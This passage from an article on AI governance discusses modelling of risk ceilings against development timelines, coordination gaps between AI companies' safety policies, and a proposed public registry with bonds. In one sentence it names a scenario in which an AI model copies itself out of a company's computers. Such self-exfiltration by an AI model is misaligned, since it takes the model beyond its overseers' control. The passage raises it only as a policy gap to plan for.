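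If safety research is less productive than assumed, a policy can't keep both its limit on danger and its development dates. A ceiling on danger would delay development by 25 months if the research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes how a company divides its computing power keeps the dates but lets the danger vary. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development keeps dangerous models in use for longer. A regulator should say in advance whether it would give up the limit or the dates, since otherwise a rival's progress or a public scare will determine the choice.

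A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or about 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated policies do much better only because the danger stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. Legislators who favor a monthly ceiling would do better to limit the total danger over the whole period too.

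Gan assumes that companies obey, that computing power grows whatever the rule, and that the rival does nothing except set the 12-month limit. The starting numbers are one group's judgements. The largest assumption is that outside assessors can measure the monthly danger, but nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces it. Until someone can, a risk ceiling is another trigger that nobody can check. The calculation is still useful because it shows what to measure. If AI arrives late, governments have years to find out how productive safety research is, and each improvement in the lower bound makes the two promises easier to keep. If it arrives early, governments may have to give up one of the promises.

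### Knowing what the others will do

Anthropic dropped its promise partly because its rivals had made no matching one, and Gan's model leaves rivals out. Mengesha thinks this lack of coordination is the main gap in company policies. Each company has its own triggers, sorted by type of danger, and none knows how the others would respond in a crisis. Some events would also fall between the triggers. An AI model might copy itself out of a company's computers but be unable to improve itself, and the policies don't specify who should do what in that case.

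Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. When they don't know how much money will prevent it, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Each expects the others to give too little, so giving seems pointless. AI companies are in a similar position, since they disagree about which abilities are dangerous and can't see one another's plans.

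The paper proposes a public registry. A government body would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if the conditions for acting were met and they did nothing. Other fields have similar arrangements. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time.

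Companies have reason to resist, because a vague plan leaves them room to bargain with regulators and a trigger that fires by mistake is embarrassing and expensive. The registry is also untested. The paper's description of existing policies was already out of date when it appeared in March 2026, because it described firm commitments to halt and Anthropic had removed its own a month earlier.

Anthropic would have kept its bond in that episode, because it rewrote the policy rather than ignoring a trigger, and it would lose the bond only for failing to act. A registry could close this gap by delaying any weaker plan until a year after the company files it. It could also accept conditional plans. A company that won't pause alone may promise to pause if its two closest rivals do, and if all three filed that promise, they would have an agreement to pause together.
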